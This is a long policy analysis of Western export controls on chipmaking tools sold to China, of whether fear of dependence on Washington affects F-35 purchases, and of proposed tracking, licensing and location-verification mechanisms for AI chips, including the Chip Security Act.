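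The record since 2022 supports Dassen for most kinds of equipment. The two leading Chinese toolmakers, NAURA and AMEC, roughly doubled their revenue between 2022 and 2024. They mainly make tools for etching and depositing material, where American companies had been the strongest suppliers. Chinese chip factories had little reason to risk their output on unproven local machines until the controls often left them no choice. The toolmakers then gained customers who could tell them what was going wrong with their machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing was also requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers.

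Chinese progress in lithography has been much slower. SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion DUV machine in 2025, according to the Financial Times, but it was meant for 28-nanometre chips, which the leading companies first made in about 2011. China's EUV machine was still a prototype. In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said Chinese demand for chipmaking equipment remained strong. ASML would presumably be selling far fewer lithography machines in China if good Chinese ones were available in quantity.

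China had been spending heavily to replace foreign chip technology since at least 2014, so American controls did not create the policy. They mainly changed the behaviour of companies that would have preferred to keep buying abroad. The MATCH Act would therefore probably do less to push factories towards Chinese tools than Dassen implies in etching, where the switch is well under way, and more in lithography, where they still prefer ASML. Even in lithography, stronger demand for a local machine would not make its lenses easier to polish. The bill could plausibly hold back Chinese production for several years and still leave ASML with a serious competitor afterwards.

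### Has it slowed China?

Export controls have probably slowed China's production of advanced chips, but service withdrawals are only part of the reason. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. The ban on EUV sales is the most obvious cause, though restrictions on memory and other tools also matter. China's total chip output rose by 22% in 2024, according to official statistics, but most of those chips were simple ones that the controls do not cover.

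The stated aim was to slow China. In September 2022, three weeks before the new rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The rules contained no offer to restore service if China changed its military or industrial policy, and the MATCH Act contains none either. The Act would expire after five years regardless of what China did. Because neither contains a demand that China could comply with, the four conditions for a political effect cannot be met.

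Beijing moved further in the direction Washington disliked. In May 2024 it set up a third state investment fund for chips, worth about $47 billion, and it has since discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. A threat with a clear demand might still work. ZTE, the Chinese telecommunications company, had to stop most of its business in 2018 when Washington cut off its American supplies. Within three months it had paid $1 billion, set aside another $400 million and replaced its board, and Washington lifted the ban. But ZTE was a company trying to survive, and the demand concerned its own management. Washington has never made China's government a comparable offer on chips.

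### Retaliation through metals and rare earths

China controls some supplies of its own, and has used them soon after each tightening of the rules:

- In July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its first DUV rules, China announced export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.
- In December 2024, a day after new American controls on chipmaking tools, it banned exports of both metals to the United States.
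- In October 2025, ten days after Washington extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies, it announced its widest controls on rare earths, which are needed for strong magnets. Some applied to goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material.

The last of these led to a truce between Presidents Trump and Xi on 30 October 2025. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for the same period. The deal also covered tariffs, which Trump had threatened to raise sharply, so both sides had several reasons to settle. Still, the United States suspended an export control within weeks of a Chinese threat to supplies. None of the American service withdrawals has produced a comparable change in Chinese policy.

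The Netherlands had similar trouble in autumn 2025, when it took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch minister suspended the order in November. If the MATCH Act becomes law, China might again single out the Dutch, who are easier to hurt than the United States. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the American bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

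### The Netherlands under pressure

The MATCH Act makes its demand of the Netherlands and Japan, the other main maker of such tools, rather than of China. It meets Schelling's requirements for a compellent threat unusually well, because it sets a deadline and specifies exactly which controls would be enough. If an ally adopts those controls, Washington may lift its own controls on that ally's exports. If the ally later weakens them, Washington must reimpose its controls within 60 days of finding this. The Senate version also states that an agreement reached partly through "positive incentives" would be the best and most lasting solution.

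The sponsors present the bill as a matter of fairness as well as security. American toolmakers have lost Chinese customers to foreign competitors that face looser rules. The bill would extend American jurisdiction to foreign products made with American technology, according to the Office of Representative Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. The April substitute also forbids extensions that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies. Dutch politicians could reasonably conclude that the bill is partly about market share.

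Their objections are mainly about who decides. The government told Politico in November that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 26 November nearly every party present in a parliamentary debate backed a motion asking Congress not to pass the bill in its current form. The motion says that the Netherlands shares American security concerns and already has very strict export rules (Nieuws.nl, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026). Parliament then wrote directly to Congress, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological lead it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

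In September, Prime Minister Rob Jetten was confident of finding a solution with the American government, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten rekent op oplossing voor dreigende restricties ASML* (2026). On 4 December he announced that the cabinet would send Congress a letter of its own. He called the bill extremely unwise and unnecessary, and said that Europe must be able to decide its own economic future (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026)).

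Past behaviour suggests that the Dutch may give way in part. They introduced their DUV rules in 2023 after months of American pressure, and in 2024 they took over licensing of the two older models that Washington had begun to restrict without them. Both decisions fit a pattern in which the Dutch tighten their export rules to keep control of them. They also had their own security reasons, so American pressure may have affected when they acted more than what they decided. Complying with the MATCH Act would be a much bigger step, because ASML would have to stop servicing machines it has already sold to longstanding customers.

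Washington may not need Dutch consent. Under the April substitute, if the allies missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would write directly to the heads of foreign toolmakers, explaining the new rules and the penalties for breaking them. Besides Cymer, ASML has American customers and thousands of employees in the United States, so it would find an American order very hard to ignore, even if the Dutch government said the order had no force in the Netherlands.

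## Has fear of dependence changed which fighter jets countries buy?

Fear of depending on the United States has slowed some decisions about the F-35 since March 2025, but Lockheed Martin has lost few orders because of it so far. Spain turned the jet down, saying it wanted to support European industry. Switzerland is cutting its order because of the price. Portugal's defence minister did cite dependence, but Portugal has yet to choose a jet. Denmark, Belgium and the United Kingdom, which already own F-35s, decided to buy more. The largest purchase still undecided is Canada's, for 72 of the 88 jets it planned to buy.

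### What governments said and what they ordered

| Buyer | Date | F-35s | Main stated reason | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Review ordered March 2025 | 88 planned | Value for money and changed relations with Washington; later, industrial benefits | 16 committed, two received; review open in late October 2026 |
| Portugal | Minister's doubts, March 2025 | None ordered | Whether the United States is predictable | No decision expected in 2026 |
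| United Kingdom | June 2025 | 12 | NATO's nuclear mission | Part of a planned batch of 27 |
| Belgium | July 2025 | 11 more | NATO targets | Would bring the fleet to 45 |
| Spain | August 2025 | None ordered | European industry | Seeking a new partner for a future fighter |
| Denmark | October 2025 | 16 more | NATO targets and a stronger air force | Would bring the fleet to 43 |
| Switzerland | December 2025 | About 30 instead of 36 | Price | First jets due in 2028 |

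The three governments that chose to buy more jets account for 39 in total, although Britain's 12 are part of a long-standing plan for 138. Switzerland is cutting about six. If Canada stopped at 16, the loss of 72 jets would turn the overall increase into a decrease.

### Where dependence was the reason

The most direct statement came from Nuno Melo, the Portuguese defence minister, who told the newspaper Público in March 2025 that Portugal could not ignore the geopolitical situation when it replaced its F-16s. He worried that a less predictable ally might restrict the use, maintenance or components of Portugal's jets.

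His position has since become less clear. In July 2026 he said that a technical evaluation and the geopolitical context would both count (ECO's *Ministro da Defesa promete substituição dos caças F-16 para “breve”* (2026)). In October he said Portugal would consider its relationship with Washington and would not decide in 2026 (ECO's *Nuno Melo quer serviço militar voluntário em 2027* (2026)). Considering that relationship could help the F-35 as easily as hurt it, since a small ally may buy American jets to stay on good terms with Washington.

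Two weeks before Melo's October interview, the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said in Lisbon that Portugal should buy the F-35, but that the choice was its government's (Executive Digest, *Rubio defende que Portugal compre aviões norte-americanos F-35*, 2026). João Gomes Cravinho, a former Portuguese defence minister, had just called such a purchase a grave error (Valduga, *Ex-ministro da Defesa de Portugal diz que comprar o F-35 seria um*, 2026). Portugal also has offers of two European jets, the Rafale and the Eurofighter (Libertad Digital, *Dassault y Airbus ofrecen sus cazas Rafale y Eurofighter a Portugal*, 2026).

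In March 2025 Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, voiced the same fear more strongly. He wrote that he regretted his part in choosing the F-35. He could imagine the United States demanding Greenland and threatening to disable Denmark's weapons if Denmark refused. The government still announced seven months later that it would buy 16 more F-35s.

In September 2025, Denmark chose the Franco-Italian SAMP/T over the American Patriot for long-range air defence. Officials cited price and delivery times. Switzerland has also been looking for a European fallback because its Patriots are late (Ruitenberg 2026, *Patriot production delays prompt Switzerland to seek European air-defense fallback*). Both countries kept their American fighters and looked to Europe for equipment that was easier to replace. Fear of dependence may affect purchases in this way, although late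 deliveries alone would be reason enough to look to Europe.

### Price and tariffs

Switzerland is cutting its F-35 order because of cost. Its government had assured the public that the contract for 36 jets had a fixed price. The Swiss Federal Audit Office warned in 2022 that this was not legally certain, and a parliamentary committee has since found that the fixed price never existed. Larson (2026) reports in *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter* that keeping all 36 would cost 1.1 billion francs more than the ceiling of 6.035 billion, so the government will ask for another 394 million and accept about 30 jets. By those figures, giving up six jets saves about 706 million francs, or about 118 million each.

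Switzerland's defence minister, Martin Pfister, said in September 2026 that "we have no fixed price, and that is a problem" (Heimann (2026), *F-35-Fixpreis war für Verteidigungsminister Pfister ein Fehler*). The lower house of parliament nevertheless refused that month to halt the F-35 purchase, according to Swissinfo's *Parliament approves CHF3.4 billion for Swiss Armed Forces* (2026). By then Switzerland had paid the United States almost 500 million francs ahead of schedule, as Meier (2026) reported in *Schweiz hat USA vorzeitig 500 Millionen Franken für F-35 überwiesen*.

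Switzerland's dispute over price also involves dependence. Washington called the fixed price a misunderstanding, and the contract gave Switzerland no court in which to challenge that. A buyer in that position would probably also struggle to enforce a promise about spare parts.

Tariffs are a weaker explanation for the Swiss cut. President Trump put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods in August 2025, and some Swiss politicians wanted to cancel the jets in response. The government refused, and announced the smaller order that December, after Washington had agreed to lower the tariff to 15%. Corriere del Ticino's *F-35, la spesa non deve decollare* (2025) reports that the government blamed inflation for the extra money it needed.

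In Canada, fear of dependence is harder to separate from concerns about tariffs and price. Prime Minister Mark Carney ordered the review on 14 March 2025, the day he took office, during Trump's trade war against Canada. Three months later, the country's auditor general reported that the estimated cost of the 88 jets had risen 46%, from C$19 billion to C$27.7 billion, excluding at least C$5.5 billion for infrastructure and weapons. Stephen Fuhr, who is responsible for defence procurement and used to fly Canada's current fighters, has called the F-35 unaffordable (Buckby, 2026, *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets*).

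The audit would give Canada a reason to reconsider the purchase under any American president. The trade war better explains why the review began when it did, and perhaps why it has lasted so long. Leaving the order for 72 jets undecided gives Canada leverage in trade talks, which it would lose by announcing a decision.

### Industry and interoperability

Spain's defence ministry said in August 2025 that its plans involved the Eurofighter now and the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a planned European fighter, later. El País reported that the aim was to put European industry first, according to Breaking Defense's *Spain rules out F-35 order, prioritizes Eurofighter and FCAS*. Spain helps build the Eurofighter and had already ordered 45 more. It was also quarrelling with Trump over military spending, which probably made an American purchase less attractive, but the ministry did not say it feared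 a cut-off.

Spain's decision against the F-35 could leave its navy without jets that can operate from its only aircraft-carrying ship. The navy expects to retire its Harriers in about 2030, and the short take-off version of the F-35 is the only modern Western jet that could replace them. Admiral Teodoro López Calderón, Spain's chief of defence, said in July 2025 that the country had no alternative to the F-35 with comparable stealth or sensors. The head of the air force also opposed ordering more Eurofighters, because a structural fault in that type could ground the whole fleet (Army Recognition's *Spain ends talks with US for F-35 fighter jets and renews interest*).

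FCAS then collapsed in June 2026, when Germany and France ended the joint fighter because the manufacturers, Dassault and Airbus, could not agree (RTVE, 2026, *España apuesta por buscar alternativas para el proyecto de cazas europeos cerrado*). Spain has since been in contact with Sweden (Fernández, 2026, *Espanya continuarà creant un núvol de combat aeri després de fracassar el*). It also set aside more than €1 billion to keep its fighter industry going while it negotiates with Germany (Pita, 2026, *Defensa lanza un plan de transición de 1.000 millones para la industria*). Spain was willing to wait until about 2040 for a European stealth jet and may now have to wait longer.

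In Canada, industrial benefits have become central to the case against buying all 88 F-35s. If Canada chose the Gripen, its Swedish maker, Saab, would build the jet there with several leading Canadian aerospace firms, according to Pugliese's *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab* (2026). Defence Minister David McGuinty said in October that the review of the F-35 purchase was considering industrial benefits and autonomous aircraft that can fly alongside fighters (The Canadian Press, *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets*, 2026).

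The need to work with allied forces favours the F-35. Belgium and Denmark can add jets to a type their crews already know and many of their neighbours fly. Britain wants the F-35A because it can carry American nuclear bombs for NATO. The bombs would remain in American custody, so Britain accepted more dependence for the sake of the mission. A few weeks after Britain announced its plan to buy the F-35A, its National Audit Office put the whole-life cost of the country's F-35s at £71 billion, well above the defence ministry's figure of £57 billion. It also found that too few of the jets were available, partly because of a worldwide shortage of spares.

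Interoperability may matter less for Canada than supporters of the F-35 suggest. In June 2026 the American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, said that a mixed fleet would not endanger Norad, the two countries' joint air-defence command (Ha, 2026, *‘One decision will not kill Norad,’ U.S. ambassador says of Canada’s possible*). That month, industry sources said that Ottawa was considering a combined fleet of more than 88 F-35s and Gripens (Charron, 2026, *Ottawa eying larger fighter jet fleet of F-35s and Gripens*).

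A cheaper F-35 would probably satisfy Switzerland, and enough factory work might satisfy Canada, but neither would address Melo's original worry about parts and maintenance. Canada's preferred alternative, the Gripen, needs an American engine, which also suggests that dependence is not Canada's main concern.

### Would another jet make a buyer independent?

The Gripen E has a single F414 engine from the American company GE Aerospace. Sweden therefore needs American consent to export the jet, and Washington could later refuse licences for engine parts. In 1978 Washington blocked the sale of an earlier Swedish fighter, the Viggen, to India because the Viggen's engine came from an American design.

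Saab would find it hard to fit a different engine to the Gripen. The Gripen's F414 produces about 98 kilonewtons of thrust with its afterburner on, while each of the Eurofighter's two engines produces about 90 and each of the Rafale's two about 75. The Gripen would lose roughly 8% of its thrust with a Eurofighter engine and 23% with a Rafale engine. Saab would also have to adapt the fuselage and air intake, rewrite the engine controls and repeat much of the flight testing, which would take years.

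The Gripen would still remove some forms of American control. Canada could get the jet's software from Sweden and prepare its own threat data, and it would not need ALIS or ODIN. It could also store spare engines before a dispute began. But operating both F-35s and Gripens would protect Canada less than having two types of aircraft normally does, because Washington could withhold support for both, though the Gripens would probably last longer without it.

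France's Rafale has a French engine, radar and mission software, and fewer American parts. But even a small American part can hold up a sale. In 2018 Egypt's plan to buy more Rafales ran into trouble because the SCALP cruise missile it wanted with them contained an American component, which France had to look for a way to replace.

A Rafale owner still depends on France for upgrades, parts and major repairs, and France has also cut off customers. In 1967 President de Gaulle stopped the delivery of 50 Mirage fighters to Israel, which went on to pay for them in full. A buyer that chooses the Rafale is betting that France will be a more reliable supplier than the United States over the next 40 years, which may be sensible for a member of the European Union.

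Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain share control of the Eurofighter. Any of them can obstruct an export, as Germany did with Turkey's order until July 2025. This arrangement is much better for Spain than for an outside customer, because the other three countries need the parts that Spanish factories make for every jet.

### What buyers can negotiate

A government can also reduce its dependence without changing supplier, most commonly by arranging local repair. A Dutch depot at Woensdrecht overhauls F-35 engines for the Netherlands and other European operators. The depot still needs parts and technical data from the manufacturer, but other air forces would suffer if Washington cut it off. GE has agreed with the Canadian company Magellan to overhaul the Gripen's engine in Mississauga, Ontario, Buckby reports. This would make Canadian Gripens easier to support, but the engine would remain subject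 to American export rules.

Assembling jets locally costs more. RUAG, a Swiss state-owned defence company, was going to assemble four of Switzerland's F-35s at Emmen, partly to learn skills it could use in maintenance. It will now assemble three (Rauch, 2026, *F-35 und das Projekt Rigi*). According to SRF's *Rückschlag für Ruag*, this is because RUAG's work is too expensive.

Buying spare parts early is simpler. Canada has ordered spares along with its first 16 jets, The Canadian Press reports. But uninstalled F-35 parts belong to the American government, so the protection they offer Canada depends on where they are kept and who controls them. A buyer that wants a reserve it can rely on should ask to store the parts at home and to keep using them during a dispute. It also has to work out which parts its jets will need, such as tyres or cockpit canopies.

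National data laboratories reduce a buyer's dependence on its supplier for threat data, which a stock of parts cannot do. Britain prepares threat data for its Eurofighters at RAF Waddington in Lincolnshire, so it can update the data without asking an American laboratory. It could not get the same arrangement for the F-35. Other F-35 customers, most of which buy far fewer jets, are unlikely to do better.

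Access to source code, the human-readable form of a program, reduces a buyer's dependence most, because it lets the buyer change how the aircraft behaves and add its own weapons. Saab promised Brazil this access while competing for an order for 36 Gripens, which it won. Brazilian engineers then helped to develop the jet, though Brazil still depends on GE for the engines. Sellers of more sought-after aircraft have less reason to agree to such access. Indian newspapers reported in 2025 that France would not give India the Rafale's source code.

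A buyer gains most from these terms if it secures them before signing, while the seller still wants the order. They also have limits. Turkey made parts for the F-35, which should have made it costly to exclude, but Washington removed it from the program anyway.

### Current owners and future customers

The countries that already had F-35s bought more, while Spain and Portugal, which had none, were freer to refuse or wait. This would fit the idea that dependence keeps current owners buying the same jet and deters new customers. An air force that changes fighters has to pay for new weapons and training, and run two fleets during the switch. Seven countries are too few to prove the pattern, and Spain's interest in its own industry could explain its decision even if it had no fear of a cut-off.

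Slow replacement would allow Washington to keep its hold on existing owners for decades while losing future sales. Suppose air forces keep a fighter for 35 years and replace their fleets at evenly spread dates. In the 21 months from March 2025 to December 2026, only 5% of fleets would come up for replacement:

1.75 / 35 = 0.05

Even if every one of those buyers had rejected American jets, the other 95% would still have the same fleets. Buying a new fighter can also be slow. Canada first announced in July 2010 that it would buy the F-35, and its air force received its first two jets in October 2026. A government that became worried about dependence in 2025 might not have a different fighter in service until well into the 2030s.

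Most buyers stayed, and they may have decided the risk was small. None of the seven countries has cancelled a firm order and named dependence as the reason. Denmark is especially strong evidence for this view, because it chose to add to its 27 jets during an open dispute with Washington over Greenland. Lock-in better explains why an owner keeps its fleet than why it enlarges it.

Turkey's behaviour also supports the objection. It still wants its original 100 F-35s, even though it was removed from the programme, has Eurofighters on order and is developing its own stealth jet. Its government evidently thinks the aircraft is worth the risk of another cut-off. Other governments may reach the same conclusion while the F-35 is the only Western stealth fighter they can buy. The next one may be the jet that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing together and aim to have in service by 2035.

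## Which of these controls would work on AI chips?

The controls most likely to work on AI chips are refusing to sell new ones and renting out computing power instead of selling the hardware. Chips that a buyer already owns need little upkeep, so losing the maker's support would weaken the buyer only slowly. Software can already report where chips are, and a bill that Congress may pass in December 2026 could make location checks compulsory for exported chips. Researchers have also designed chips that would stop working without a fresh licence, but no company is known to sell AI chips with this feature.

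### Where the proposals came from

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that ordinary export controls have to be broad to be effective. That breadth hurts American companies and encourages foreign ones to remove American technology from their supply chains. If chips could report or limit what their owners did with them, the US government might prevent dangerous uses while allowing more sales. The paper called this "on-chip governance" and said it could also protect users' privacy.

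In the same month the American research organisation RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, which examined two designs. In one, a chip would work only with a valid licence, which its owner could load without connecting the chip to the internet. In the other, a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips, so a buyer could not combine many small purchases into one supercomputer.

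Researchers now use the term hardware-enabled mechanism for any function of a chip or its firmware (the basic software stored on it) that reports or limits how or where the chip is used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that some of these functions could also benefit the chip's owner. Controls on the links between chips could help protect an AI model from theft, and a location report could prove that the owner had not passed chips to a banned buyer.

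### Remote commands

An AI chip could conceivably accept a remote shutdown command, but no public evidence shows that any AI chip on sale does. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, said its products contain no kill switches during a dispute with Beijing over its H20 chip in August 2025. Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to say this, as Lockheed Martin did when it said the same about the F-35, but nobody has published code or an incident that contradicts Nvidia's claim.

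Even if a chip had a remote disablement function, the command would have to reach it. A data centre's owner controls the network around the chips and can run many kinds of work without an outside connection. A remote command would therefore be most reliable against customers who did not expect it, and much less reliable against a government that had prepared for a dispute.

### Licences that expire

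An expiring licence avoids this problem because the chip stops when nothing arrives. In general outline, it would work like this:

1. The maker gives each chip its own identity and a way to recognise messages from the licensing authority.
2. The authority issues a digitally signed licence for that chip, valid for a set time or amount of computing.
3. The chip checks the signature and keeps count of the time or computing it has used.
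4. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner loads a new one.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes two versions of an off-switch for AI chips. A firmware version would be faster to introduce because it would use security hardware that chips already contain. A newer design would build thousands of small security blocks into future chips, and each block would check separately for a current authorisation. This design would be considerably more secure, but it could not be added to chips that buyers already have.

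Nvidia already sells some software with licences of this kind. Its program for dividing one chip among several virtual computers loses performance if it cannot obtain a valid licence. But customers can use the chip without that program, so the licence does not control use of the chip itself.

The length of the licence would determine how quickly a cut-off took effect. If licences lasted 90 days and their expiry dates were spread evenly, half the chips would stop within 45 days after renewals stopped, and all of them within 90. A seven-day licence would let the exporter cut off chips much faster, but a week-long failure at the licensing authority could then stop every customer's chips, including those of allies.

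Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips as a physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill now before Congress covers only tracking. Foster intends to propose the rest in 2027, in a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

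### Tamper resistance

Any control inside a chip has to resist tampering by the chip's owner, who may hold the chip for years and have help from government laboratories. Otherwise, an exporter relying on the control could lose it as soon as a dispute began.

Researchers therefore set a high standard. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips to automatically enforce rules that several countries have agreed on. It requires the design to resist tampering by states and to be fully open source, so that every party can check that the mechanism does only what it should. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* accepts that a firmware version of its off-switch might not survive a sophisticated physical attack. No published test shows an AI chip meeting the standard against a determined state.

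Inspecting a chip's design would not settle who gives permission to use it. If the exporter alone issues licences, a buyer has good reason to fear being cut off over an unrelated dispute. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions the alternative of requiring several parties to approve a chip's use. That could reassure the buyer, but any party whose approval was essential could block a renewal. The parties would therefore have to agree on how many approvals were enough.

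### Location checks by signal delay

Location checks rely on the fact that a signal takes time to travel. A server sends a message to a chip, the chip signs its reply so that the server knows which chip is answering, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The chip can be no further away than:

d = vT / 2

Here T is the round-trip time and v is the speed of a signal in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after eight milliseconds. The chip is then at most 800 km away. Hainan, an island in southern China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China.

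A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because busy networks and indirect cables add delay. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply could be in China, or in Malaysia on a poor connection. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at finding a missing one, and it needs servers reasonably close to each approved site. Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report, said the method would identify the country a chip was in, TechSpot reports.

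There is some evidence that this is practical. Two sources said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for compulsory checks, says that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chip. Alphabet's case is better evidence than the prototypes about scale, but weaker evidence about security, because Alphabet has no reason to fool its own tracking system.

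In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Reuters reported at the time that the software would estimate a chip's location partly from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia said the software only reads data and cannot switch chips off. At first, customers could choose whether to use it.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use software that verifies the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia can insist on this because they want its next chips.

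A smuggler will not install the software, but missing reports could still be useful. If a company bought 10,000 chips and only 8,000 report from its data centres, auditors know to ask about the other 2,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that the software helps to detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). According to Faisal, he acknowledged at the same hearing that computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally.

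### Firmware and driver updates

Nvidia could withhold updates without designing anything new. It supplies the firmware on its chips and the drivers that let other software use the chips. Recent Nvidia chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so an owner cut off from updates could not easily write replacement firmware.

If the supplier withheld software updates, the chips would continue to run on the last version they had received. Over time, the owner would miss security fixes, and some newer software would not work with the old drivers. Nobody has published an estimate of how much performance the chips would lose. The loss would probably be small in the first year and later depend on the skill of the owner's programmers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, wrote some of its own low-level code to get more out of Nvidia chips when it trained its V3 model in 2024, which suggests that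 the best Chinese teams could manage without updates for some time.

Withholding updates from one country would also be difficult. Nvidia lets anyone download many of its drivers, and a customer in another country could pass on a copy. The F-35's mission data is easier to withhold because American laboratories prepare it for particular countries.

### Repair and replacement

Makers and their approved partners can limit repairs and replacements of faulty chips to customers in good standing. American export rules already prevent Nvidia from supporting banned chips in China, but this control is weak because other companies can do the repairs. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia's AI chips, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month.

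AI chips are easier to repair than a jet partly because a data centre can lose a chip without danger, whereas an F-35 can't fly safely with a worn engine part. An engineer can remove the faulty chip, keep the others running and use its parts to repair other chips. Small workshops can't fix some faults, such as damage inside the processor, and the owner then needs a new chip. In those cases, withholding repair amounts to refusing to sell a replacement.

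### Rented computing power

Renting out chips gives the exporter its strongest existing control. The customer sends work to a data centre over the internet, so the operator can close the account within minutes. The customer cannot stockpile computing time, just as Ukraine could not stockpile Starshield connections. Tamper resistance also matters much less, because the operator keeps the hardware.

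In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using its cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The cut-off took effect at once, but the intelligence unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere in August, soon after the story appeared. A customer that has copies of its data and another provider loses little more than time. Switching would be harder for a customer whose models need tens of thousands of advanced chips, because it would have far fewer alternative providers.

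Whoever runs the data centre controls remote access to the chips, and that is often not the company or country that exported them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott cites reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. If a Malaysian company owns those chips, Nvidia cannot close the Chinese customer's account itself. The US government has to persuade the Malaysian company to do it, or threaten to cut off its supply of chips.

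American officials are trying to extend their control to computing power rented remotely. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access, arguing that buyers could otherwise use foreign data centres to get round limits on sensitive technology, IANS reports. A second bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, also covers remote access by Chinese companies. These measures could bring Washington much closer to being able to cut off rented computing power, although officials would still have to identify the real customer.

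### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to help establish where advanced AI chips are, but it would not require any means of turning them off. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that an early draft of the bill avoided language suggesting compulsory kill switches, and that it prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also postponed more intrusive methods, such as slowing a chip down, until officials had studied whether they were feasible.

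Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) lists the main choices as on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers. The Commerce Department would decide which to require, and could require only one.

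The options differ greatly in strictness. An audit means sending someone to count chips, as American inspectors count exported missiles. A July 2025 draft filed with the House Rules Committee describes attestation as a periodic certificate from a company headquartered in the United States, which would have to show that it kept continuous and secure control of the chips. That would suit an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian owner could not use it. In Newsroom America's account, the location option is the toughest because a chip would have to signal its location when it came online.

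In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compared the bill's deadlines with those in the original version. The last column below assumes that the bill becomes law at the end of December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 text | March 2026 text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First security measures for exported chips | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
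| Study of stronger measures | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Requirement for stronger measures | Compulsory if judged appropriate | Optional, within two years of the study | December 2030 |

A version filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June kept the one-year deadline for the first measures, though the Commerce Department could act sooner. The main requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it is not clear that it would cover chips already installed in a foreign data centre. Chips are selling so quickly that each year of delay leaves a large number outside the rule.

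Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits. The objection is reasonable, because a dishonest owner with a few weeks' warning could bring chips back for the count. Another weakness is that the bill lets the Commerce Department record every exported chip's location and user but does not require it to. Rehman points out that such records could later help verify a treaty.

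### Is chip tracking feasible?

The chip industry says tracking may not be feasible. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups called the bill's requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first (Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). In March 2026 the association described the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

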